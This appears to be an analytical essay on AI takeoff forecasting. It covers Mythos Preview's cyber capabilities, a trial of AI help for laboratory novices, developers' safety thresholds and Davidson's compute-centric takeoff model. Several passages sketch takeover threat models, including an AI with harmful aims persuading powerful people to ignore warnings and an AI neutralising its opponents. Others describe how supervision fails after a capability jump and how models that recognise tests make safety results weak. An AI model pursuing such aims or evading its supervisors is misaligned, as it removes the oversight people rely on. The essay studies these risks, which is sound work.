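AISI also tested whether models could attack two simulated company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack on one network in 6 of 10 attempts, and on the other, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10. The networks were small and undefended, and each test began with the attacker already inside, so the results are weak evidence of how models would perform against a well-defended company.

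Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. Seven months is far less than the ten years AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity, but it is a long time in this field. If the length of feasible tasks doubles every 4.7 months, seven extra months multiply it by about 2.8. This conversion is rough because Epoch AI and AISI measure different things.

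Epoch AI's benchmarks mostly test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding unknown flaws. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262 percent more in May. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

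But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in computing credits, so people were also searching much harder. Spending more on the same model can greatly improve its results. The Decoder reports that when Lyptus Research let an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.3 Codex, process five times as much text, the length of task it could complete rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

The open-source program curl offers a rough check because its maintainers had already searched its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw that those tools had missed, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was much better than the earlier tools. But curl is only one program, and it had been checked unusually well. Contrary to Epoch AI, IAPS's policy analysis *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* identifies the discovery of unknown flaws as the model's most significant advance.

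The public evidence best supports a moderate jump in models' ability to develop attacks, on top of a trend that was already speeding up. It does not establish a jump in their ability to find flaws on a fixed budget. But the two skills are connected, because a model that can build a working attack can confirm that a suspected flaw is real, which saves people from investigating false alarms.

### More flaws, but not proportionally more attacks

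*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded software flaws in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, whose 2026 count was slightly lower, recorded 48,150 for all of 2025. The increase was larger than specialists had expected. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026) describes a mid-year forecast of roughly 66,000 for 2026, already more than 46 percent above the original forecast.

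Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the increase in reported flaws. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with only 442 of the year's flaws by 9 November, or about half a percent, so the increase did not depend on one exceptional model. Many researchers and companies were using AI tools to search code. Changes in reporting practices also contributed.

Attacks grew much more slowly, at least in the first half of the year. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* from VulnCheck lists 495 flaws first known to have been exploited in those six months, or 1.4 percent of the flaws published, down from 1.9 percent a year earlier. The Next Web reports that the number of exploited flaws grew 10 percent from the previous six months, while the number published grew 45 percent. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, which VulnCheck compares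 with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025.

Attackers did not favour the flaws that AI had found, either. They had exploited 14 of the 1,061 that VulnCheck attributed to AI, or 1.3 percent. One likely reason is that attackers already had plenty of flaws to exploit. A criminal group with more ways into computers than staff to use them gains little from another thousand. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was, for now, helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

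The number of exploited flaws can grow even when the exploited share is steady. Cornelißen reports that the share was still about 1.4 percent in November. If that applies to the whole year, attackers had exploited about 1,400 flaws by mid-November, some 900 of them after June. The monthly rate after June would then be about two and a half times the rate in the first half of the year. But the November figure may repeat the one from July, in which case this calculation is not evidence of an increase.

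Google's data are more worrying. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google's finding that the number of exploitations had grown by almost 100 percent. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Neither Google's figure nor VulnCheck's measures harm directly, because both count a flaw used against one company the same as one used against a million people.

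Google identified an attacker who planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw on a wide scale, using a method that Google believes AI developed. Google thinks it may have prevented the operation. In October, a run of critical disclosures became known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but he takes the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

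People could not fix flaws as fast as AI found them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software and knew of 97 fixes, according to figures quoted on a mailing list of the security project Openwall (2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and counted 629 fixes (Anthropic, 2026). The share fixed doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without a known fix tripled from about 1,500 to 4,458.

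The backlog is hard to measure exactly. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 94 percent of the ones they reviewed. But Anthropic had sent most of its reports directly to maintainers, and these may include false alarms. According to *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings from its November totals. VulnCheck could not reconcile an earlier claim of 421 fixes with the detailed entries in Anthropic's ledger.

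Large companies with their own security teams have adapted faster. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program cannot increase their output that quickly. AI could write more of the fixes, but someone still has to check that they don't break anything, and users have to install them.

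### A laboratory trial with novices

Biological work meets fewer of the conditions. Written advice is as easy to copy as software, but a person has to carry it out by hand, and it can take days to learn whether a step has worked.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI advice helps people with little laboratory experience. They recruited 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, for an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

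Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks represented stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and three of them formed the core set. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and assessors did not know which participants had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Neither this difference nor the differences on individual tasks were statistically significant.

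The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. The researchers designed it around expected success rates of 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without it, but the actual rates were much lower. At those lower rates, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and 69 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it. In an analysis they added after seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so a small harmful effect is possible but a very large benefit is unlikely.

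Some of the obstacles were specific to the AI models of the time, which often made mistakes in tasks that required analysing genetic sequences. Beginners would have had trouble noticing these mistakes. Other obstacles had more to do with hands-on skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because watching someone do a delicate procedure teaches things that are hard to put into words.

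The trial cannot show what models from late 2026 could do. Most of the models it used were older than GPT-5, which became available only in the trial's last two weeks. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology systems make far fewer errors when analysing sequences. Practised users might also get more out of the same model, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to it. The researchers warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

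Participants in the trial also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one continuous process, as they would in a real project. A better model might therefore raise success rates in a similar trial without enabling a beginner to do the whole job.

The UK government gave a less reassuring account when AISI published its first report on AI trends. It said AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not have done. Such claims depend on what help people would have had otherwise. Hong and colleagues compared AI with ordinary internet access, and more than half of the beginners grew cells successfully with internet access alone.

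### How capability, use and harm come apart

For an AI skill to cause harm, a model must have it, people with bad intentions must get access and put in the work, and their attempts must get past defences. Suppose AI makes finding flaws ten times as fast. If attackers have only enough staff to make twice as many attempts, and better defences halve each attempt's chance of success, the number of successful attacks stays the same.

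Harm can also rise suddenly without a jump in capability. If a developer releases an open-weight model that is as good at hacking as a closed model from six months earlier, the best available AI does not improve. But criminals who had no access to the closed model can now use the same skill without its safeguards. Attacks could then surge even if every capability index stayed on trend.

The date of a change therefore depends on what is measured. On Epoch AI's index, cyber ability moved clearly ahead of its trend in April 2026. The yearly count of recorded flaws had more than doubled by November. VulnCheck's data on early exploitation show almost no change in the first half of the year. A jump in ability is weak evidence that harm will follow soon, but a quiet period afterward is equally weak evidence of safety, since attackers may need time to learn to use the new ability.

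### Thresholds for each domain

Safety frameworks published by AI developers, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, usually describe a specific ability that would make serious harm much easier. They call for developers to test whether a model has that ability and to strengthen safeguards if it does. Because the rules apply to one domain at a time, a company can act on them without deciding whether its model is generally intelligent.

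Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known kinds of weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. Both are separate from its threshold for accelerating AI research. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

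The first classification is compatible with the trial's result. Opus 5.5 came out more than a year after most of the models in the trial. Safeguards are also meant to be ready before anyone uses a model to do harm, so a company that waited for clear evidence of beginners succeeding in a laboratory would probably act too late.

AISI also evaluates models in several areas that matter for security. Epoch AI's review includes a test of complete cyberattacks. Gemini 3 Pro failed every attempt, according to Google's report under its own safety framework. Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7 percent of attempts.

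Domain thresholds are only as reliable as the tests used to measure them. A written biology exam can overstate how much a model helps a beginner in the lab. A cyber test that every new model passes cannot be used to tell which model is more dangerous. Results can also go out of date before a model is released. For example, AISI got stronger results from a later version of Mythos Preview than from the one it tested first.

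Sudden gains are harder to plan for than gradual ones. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 was below the higher biological threshold, but doubted that the company's tests would catch a step change in advance. A developer might expect its models to cross a threshold in seven months and plan to finish its safeguards by then. A jump as large as Mythos Preview's in cyber ability would take the next model across immediately, seven months before the safeguards were due.

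## The case for starting takeoff analysis earlier, and the objections

Thresholds for hacking, weapons and AI research let companies respond to AI before anyone agrees that it is human-level. For similar reasons, some forecasters have begun measuring takeoff from an earlier point. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes the takeoff in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* as running from full automation of coding to superintelligence. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table compares this way of measuring takeoff with three others.

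| | Starting point | End point | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Roughly human-level machine intelligence | Strong superintelligence | Calendar time between the two levels |
| Christiano | No fixed level of AI | First one-year doubling of world output | Whether a four-year doubling comes first |
| Davidson | AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks | AI that could automate all of them | Share of tasks, by economic value in 2020 |
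| AI Futures Project | AI that can do all of a project's coding | Superintelligence | Capability milestones in AI research |

The period Davidson calls takeoff ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. In 2023, Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from handling 20 percent of cognitive tasks to handling all of them, and less than another year to become superintelligent. That forecast implies a takeoff of about three years by Davidson's definition and under a year by Bostrom's.

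The choice of measure matters as well as the starting point. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, and a July update raised this to about 75 percent. But after METR's report in November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. The scenario therefore looked too fast or too slow depending on the measure, though some of that difference may reflect a real acceleration between the two comparisons.

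### Davidson's compute-centric model

The most detailed takeoff analysis that starts before human-level AI is Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Davidson thought the main disagreement about takeoff speed was about how long it would take to get from AI that is hugely influential but below human level to human-level AI.

He measures takeoff from the point when AI could "readily" automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from reorganising their work around AI, and could finish reorganising within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run an AI in place of every person now doing those tasks. Cognitive tasks include nearly all office work and the mental part of physical jobs such as plumbing. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020, so the threshold stays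 the same as the economy changes.

Davidson calls the choice of 20 percent as the starting point fairly arbitrary. AI could reach 5 percent through a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, and by 50 percent it might already be transforming the world. World output was about $100 trillion a year and around half of it went to pay for labour, so at 20 percent AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year. Takeoff would count as having started even if companies had not yet adopted the AI, because the threshold is based on what AI could do.

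The next step is to estimate how much harder it is to build AI that can do everything than AI that can do a fifth of everything. Davidson measures difficulty by effective training compute. His best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, training the more capable AI would take 10^36 computing operations and training the less capable one would take 10^32. That is a factor of 10,000, but he thought anything from 10 to 100 million was plausible.

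That range is wide because the evidence is weak and points in different directions:

- GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which implies a factor of about 100,000.
- In people, a 10 percent larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points. Extending that relationship, which Davidson admits is heroic, a brain ten times as large would gain about 120 points. An AI model ten times as large might need 100 times as much training compute, so the gap could be a factor of only 100.
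- Companies find it hard to automate part of a job, because they have to reorganise the rest. An AI that can usefully take over a fifth of the work may therefore have to be nearly as capable as one that can take over all of it, which makes the gap smaller.
- Some tasks may require training in which the AI works for a month before it gets feedback, while others need only seconds. If the first 20 percent of tasks need only the short kind of training and the rest need the long kind, the gap is larger than 100,000.

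The comparison with brains also doesn't account for how uneven AI's abilities are. A system with superhuman memory but no common sense might automate a fifth of cognitive work long before any system could do the rest.

Developers cross the gap by increasing three things:

Effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Because these factors multiply, they are easiest to count in powers of ten. Davidson estimated that growing investment, without any help from AI, would add about 0.4 powers of ten a year (a factor of 2.5). Developers could also make a one-time gain of roughly one power of ten by using a larger share of the world's AI chips for a single training run.

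A gap of 10,000 is four powers of ten. The larger share of chips supplies one, and the other three, at 0.4 a year, take about seven and a half years, which Davidson rounds to eight. If the gap were only 100, or two powers of ten, the chips would still supply one, and the other would take two and a half years. Halving the number of powers of ten therefore cuts the time by two-thirds, because the one-off gain from chips covers more of a small gap.

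This is also why Davidson expects a faster takeoff if human-level AI is easy to build. The gap cannot be larger than the total progress still needed. If human-level AI comes early, developers will probably also have more room to increase their share of the world's chips.

The eight-year figure leaves out the work that AI does along the way. In the full model, AI takes over part of software research, hardware research and the wider economy, and the extra economic output helps pay for larger training runs. If AI does a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so output rises to at least 1/(1 − x) times its old level. With unlimited AI labour and Davidson's best guess about bottlenecks, the multiple could be as high as 1/(1 − x)³, which is the same as Tadepalli's cap on research effort with a substitution parameter of two-thirds. Automating 20 percent of tasks multiplies output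 by 1.25 to 2, and automating 75 percent multiplies it by 4 to 64.

A simplified calculation shows how this changes the length of each stage. Suppose that without AI's help, the share of tasks AI can do would rise evenly over eight years. Now suppose AI speeds up progress, but only by the lower factor, 1/(1 − x).

| Share of cognitive tasks AI can do | Years without AI's help | Years with AI's help |
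|---|---|---|
| 20 to 50% | 3.0 | 1.95 |
| 50 to 75% | 2.5 | 0.94 |
| 75 to 90% | 1.5 | 0.26 |
| 90 to 100% | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| **Total** | 8.0 | 3.2 |

AI's help makes the takeoff 2.5 times as fast, about the same effect as in Davidson's simulations. It also changes how the time is distributed: about 60 percent of the time passes before AI can do half the tasks, and the last tenth of the tasks takes less than three weeks. Three weeks is unrealistic because it is too short to train a new model, but the general pattern doesn't depend on that figure.

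In Davidson's full model, a more careful treatment of investment lengthens the best-guess takeoff without AI's help to about twelve years, and AI's help reduces it to about five. He then ran the model many times, drawing uncertain inputs from plausible ranges. Among runs in which AI could do every task by 2100, the median takeoff was 2.9 years, with a tenth taking less than 0.8 years and a tenth more than 12.5. The median is shorter than the best guess partly because in some runs human-level AI was easy to build, which rules out a large gap, and in others AI research was easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

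The median takeoff lengthened to 4.3 years when Davidson applied the same 20 percent threshold to software and hardware research instead of the whole economy. AI that can do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks might already do 40 percent of those in research, so even Davidson's main measure of takeoff can start after AI has begun to speed up its own development.

His personal forecast also had a median of three years, but he gave a 10% chance to less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance to more than 20. He widened the range by eye to allow for discontinuities and for delays in training and deploying AI, which the model leaves out.

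Astral Codex Ten counts sixteen main parameters in Davidson's model and about fifty others, all of them guesses to some degree. In the online version, changing the estimate of how much compute human-level AI needs easily changes the date it arrives. It is harder to find settings that stop AI research from accelerating. Assuming that extra researchers add almost nothing would do it, as would assuming that the tasks AI can't do delay all the others. But Davidson's own "conservative" settings also removed the acceleration, so the model's structure doesn't guarantee it.

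### How the forecast has aged

The model includes a moment called "wake-up", when investors and governments recognise AI's economic potential and spending begins to grow much faster. Davidson guessed this would happen around 2034. In 2023, a few months after the report came out, Astral Codex Ten wrote that this date already looked far too late.

The model's dates for AI itself may also have been too late. Its median year for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than in Open Philanthropy's previous model, *Bio Anchors*. The AI Futures Project now gives a substantial chance of AI that matches the top experts before 2028. But the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave 2050 for AI that meets a somewhat lower standard, so 2043 is not yet clearly wrong.

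The estimate of software progress is one likely source of error. Most measurements at the time showed software efficiency doubling every one to two years, but Davidson followed *Bio Anchors* in assuming 2.5 years, to be conservative. He noted that a faster rate would bring human-level AI forward by two to five years and shorten the takeoff. In a later discussion of *Bio Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten observed that only one study of algorithmic progress existed when Ajeya Cotra built the model.

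Davidson's qualitative prediction that AI would substantially speed up AI research before it could do everything has done better, and METR's findings at Anthropic fit it. Those findings do not test his three-year forecast, because that would require knowing when AI could first do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, and Davidson acknowledged that this share would be hard to measure.

Since 2023, Davidson has focused more on AI research than on the whole economy. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) expect progress to speed up as AI approaches full automation of AI research, and ask whether progress would keep accelerating.

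In November 2026, Davidson divided that feedback loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's report changed his view of the first link most, because a gain in benchmark scores equal to about two years of ordinary progress came with a far larger increase in labour than he would have expected. He still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could weaken the second link.

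Davidson concludes that the loop "could still go either way" and is less confident than the AI Futures Project that it will run away. Lifland and colleagues report that a simple model of Davidson's puts superintelligence about a year away if better software alone is enough to keep progress accelerating. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, covers why a software-only intelligence explosion would be harder to govern than one that required new chips and factories. They also argue for publishing the data that would settle whether the loop will run away, most of which AI companies keep private.

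### Four premises

The argument for starting takeoff analysis before human level has four premises:

1. AI begins to speed up its own development before it reaches human level.
2. Decisive or irreversible events may also happen before then.
3. Safety methods that developers test before a jump in capability may fail after it.
4. The early period is when people have the best chance to act.

If all four premises are true, someone who starts the analysis at human-level AI will get the timing wrong and miss some of the most important decisions. Some of the premises are better supported than others.

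The first premise has the best evidence. METR's findings at Anthropic support it, although they cover only one company. The premise doesn't require the loop to become self-sustaining, which it may never do. If human-level AI is six years away at the old pace, and AI doubles the pace now but has no further effect, human-level AI arrives in three years. A forecaster who counted AI's contribution only after human level would already be three years off when the traditional takeoff began.

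The second premise is harder to assess. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that forecasters should care most about the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. The loss would probably be gradual, and it could happen years before anyone builds the AI that does the final damage.

Kokotajlo's main argument is that advances in AI would cause both a point of no return and an economic boom, but the two might result from different advances and follow them after different delays. Suppose AI becomes good enough to transform the economy in year 3, but companies need five years to build factories and adopt it. In year 4, AI becomes good enough to help a small group capture a government, and the takeover takes one year. The point of no return then comes in year 5 and the boom in year 8, even though the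 economically useful abilities came first.

Influencing politics may also require less AI than influencing the economy. To replace millions of workers, AI has to be cheaper than they are, but a political faction that wants power could find a single system worth running even if it costs a million dollars a day. An AI with harmful aims might not need to take over a government if it could persuade powerful people to keep ignoring those who warn about it, which many of them would be inclined to do anyway.

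Some of Kokotajlo's scenarios don't require an AI with its own goals. A company or government that dismisses the risks could use AI to win the public argument. AI-generated persuasion could damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on safety measures. Rival powers could keep their best AI secret for military reasons, so it would change the balance of power without showing up in economic growth.

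Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, and anyone else would have found this very hard to reverse. But world economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies, and this is only one case, which he chose because it fits. Still, it shows that a decisive shift in power can come well before an economic boom.

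All of this counts more against using economic growth to measure takeoff than against starting the analysis at human level. In one of Kokotajlo's more detailed scenarios, a human-level AI causes the point of no return. It costs $10,000 per hour of thought, so it barely affects the economy, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Takeoff, which Bostrom measures from human level, would already have begun. The point of no return would come before human level only if weaker AI could cause it, either because the wrong people controlled it or because it was unusually good at politics or war.

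Christiano's 2018 remark about people dying before AI surpassed them at everything is a stronger claim, but it was brief and relied on a very strict standard of human level. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. That period ends in November 2027, when even the AI Futures Project is unsure whether AI will match top experts at almost everything. Christiano's view is an informed judgement about the danger, but nobody has observed such an event.

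The point of no return would be a poor place to start measuring takeoff, because people might recognise it only years afterwards. Kokotajlo instead recommends studying the *crucial period* that leads up to it. He would call a takeoff slower if there were smaller failures to learn from first, many different AI systems and projects existed, people were widely alarmed, and the world had already become strange. These conditions describe what matters in the period better than a growth rate does, but Kokotajlo concedes that they have no precise criteria. Two people could easily disagree, for example, about whether the world had become strange enough.

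### Safety tests and the time to act

The forum essay *takes on takeoff* gives the third premise as its main reason for caring about discontinuities. Some safety plans rely on each AI to supervise a slightly more capable successor. Suppose an AI can reliably check the work of one that scores up to 10 points higher on some scale of ability. A series of 10-point improvements causes no problem, but after a 25-point jump the supervisor can no longer tell good work from bad. Developers might not notice, because the method had worked every time before.

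Whether a sudden jump affects safety methods depends on which ability improves. A model that suddenly gets much better at proving theorems isn't necessarily better at deceiving its supervisors. If it suddenly gets better at recognising when it is being tested, earlier safety results may be very weak evidence that it is safe. The third premise is a good reason to look for jumps before human level, but perhaps only a few of those jumps would affect safety methods.

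The same reasoning also limits what researchers can learn from the early period. *takes on takeoff* describes techniques that fail in small models and begin to work once developers have more computing power. An AI that relied on such a technique might behave very differently from its predecessors. It would be hard to know in advance which of the many failed techniques would suddenly succeed, so even researchers who had studied every earlier model could be unprepared.

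The case for the fourth premise depends partly on how sudden the takeoff is. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that in a sudden takeoff, all the safety work has to be ready beforehand, with no chance to test it on the AI it is meant for and fix what fails. The developer of the first such system would at least control the whole process. In a gradual takeoff, people get many more chances to intervene, but no single person or organisation is in charge. Early work is useful in both cases, though the work needed would be quite different.

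A well-aligned superintelligence might solve some problems more easily than people can, which is a reason to postpone them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) identifies two exceptions: challenges that arise early and opportunities that close early. For example, a treaty that limits AI training is of little use after every country has finished the training it was meant to limit.

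Lifland and colleagues want developers to pause or substantially slow frontier development now. They expect that in 2027 there will be AI that could replace all human AI researchers, and they think companies are not on track to align it. They also think that if an American company trained such a system soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model. Takeoff analysis that started only at human-level general intelligence would start after the events they most want to prevent.

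But governments that have time to act may still not know what to do. The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed so much between August and November 2026 that a government plan based on the August forecasts would have become outdated, and the November forecasts could also be wrong. Measures that are useful over a wide range of dates, such as better security and better measurement of AI research, are easier to justify early than measures that depend on one date.

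### Whether only the last step matters

People who expect a sudden takeoff can accept that AI will do remarkable things below human level and still think they hardly matter. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans but have almost no effect on the world economy. By analogy, the future may depend almost entirely on the step from slightly below human ability to clearly above it. Before that step, people can switch a system off, repair the damage or pass a law, but afterwards a system that plans better than all of them may prevent them from doing so.

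*Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) describes a fast takeoff scenario in which vastly superhuman AI needs only months, weeks or even days to develop technologies that people would have needed centuries to create. A country six months ahead in AI could end up centuries ahead in weapons. An earlier year in which AI research ran at twice its usual speed would matter little by comparison.

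Christiano answers the chimpanzee comparison much as AI Impacts answered the argument from brain size. He argues that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make every AI system useful, including those below human level. Events in 2026 support him. AI was still worse than people at some simple tasks when it settled famous mathematical problems, a contribution no chimpanzee has come close to matching.

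Even if the last step decides everything, much of what determines how it goes will happen earlier, so the period before it is still worth studying. If the step takes less than a year, as Davidson expects, there won't be time to build a new safety programme, negotiate a treaty or replace a careless company in the lead. The developers who take the step will mostly have to rely on the security and safety methods they already have.

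The objection is much stronger if the last step depends on a new method. In Davidson's model, capability rises continuously with effective compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes seriously the possibility that someone will invent a kind of AI that works far better than today's, making earlier trends in computing power largely irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten writes that Davidson's report mostly assumes this won't happen. If the institute is right, studying the early path could still help people prepare, but it would be a poor way to predict when the last step will come or how large it will be.

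### Whether any progress would count as takeoff

If takeoff analysis doesn't have to start at human-level AI, any particular earlier starting point is hard to justify. Compilers, search engines and chip-design software all sped up computer research long before AI agents, so an analyst could argue that takeoff began in the 1950s.

A flexible starting date also lets an analyst call the same takeoff fast or slow. Suppose the world economy doubles in 16 years, then in 8, 4 and 2. The takeoff lasts 30 years if measured from the start of the first doubling, but only six if measured from the start of the four-year doubling.

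The best reply is that an early starting point can still be fixed. Davidson chose 20 percent before running the model, and he kept the weights from 2020. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI that the leading company would rather keep for coding than its human software engineers. That definition is at least as specific as "human-level", for which different definitions can easily give dates years apart. Compilers and search engines would not meet Davidson's threshold or the Automated Coder definition.

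Even a specific definition can be hard to apply. A company is unlikely to dismiss all its engineers to test whether it could manage without them, and nobody has a complete list of the economy's cognitive tasks. Starting the analysis earlier doesn't remove the measurement problem, but it lets analysts choose something easier to measure, such as a doubling in the rate of AI progress, which METR could at least estimate.

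The objection is also right about comparisons. Davidson and Bostrom measure takeoff from different starting points, so a three-year takeoff by Davidson's definition is a very different forecast from a three-year takeoff by Bostrom's. A figure for takeoff speed means little without a stated starting point.

### What trends in one field can show

The last objection is that most of the evidence for an early takeoff comes from coding, mathematics and AI research. Work in these fields is unusually easy to check, so AI may improve at it much faster than at everything else. A forecaster who extended the trend in coding to all human work could be as wrong as someone who saw computers overtake people at chess and expected them to run companies a few years later.

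Even within programming, AI results vary enormously. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* considers software jobs that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will complete half of such jobs even when they would take a person years or decades. The jobs AI could complete 90 percent of the time would be more like hours or days long, though this would depend heavily on which jobs the test included.

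That difference is too large to come from occasional random mistakes. If AI were equally likely to fail in every hour of work, a system with a two-year time horizon at 50 percent reliability would have a horizon of about three and a half months at 90 percent. A drop to hours or days suggests that the system fails at some fairly short jobs almost every time. A trend in the easier jobs is little help in predicting when AI will be able to do the others.

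In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) discusses a reader who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, and thinks it is a mistake to assume that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. Patel still expects superintelligence by 2030.

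For some purposes, a trend in one field is enough. A company deciding how to protect a model that finds software flaws needs to know how well the model finds them, not how well it does unrelated work. Similarly, if AI makes AI research twice as fast, better models will arrive sooner even if the AI doing the research is useless at most other jobs.

The objection does weaken forecasts that extrapolate from ability in one field to human-level or superhuman ability in every field. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge a smaller version of this problem. They had used METR's time horizons for coding to predict when AI would automate all coding, but it was unclear which time horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, and also use AI companies' revenue.

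The new measures are closer to what the forecasters want to know, but they don't show how AI will acquire the skills it lacks. A forecaster who predicts superintelligence from faster coding has to assume either that automated research will find ways to supply those skills or that AI can do without them. Both assumptions are plausible, but neither follows from the coding trend.
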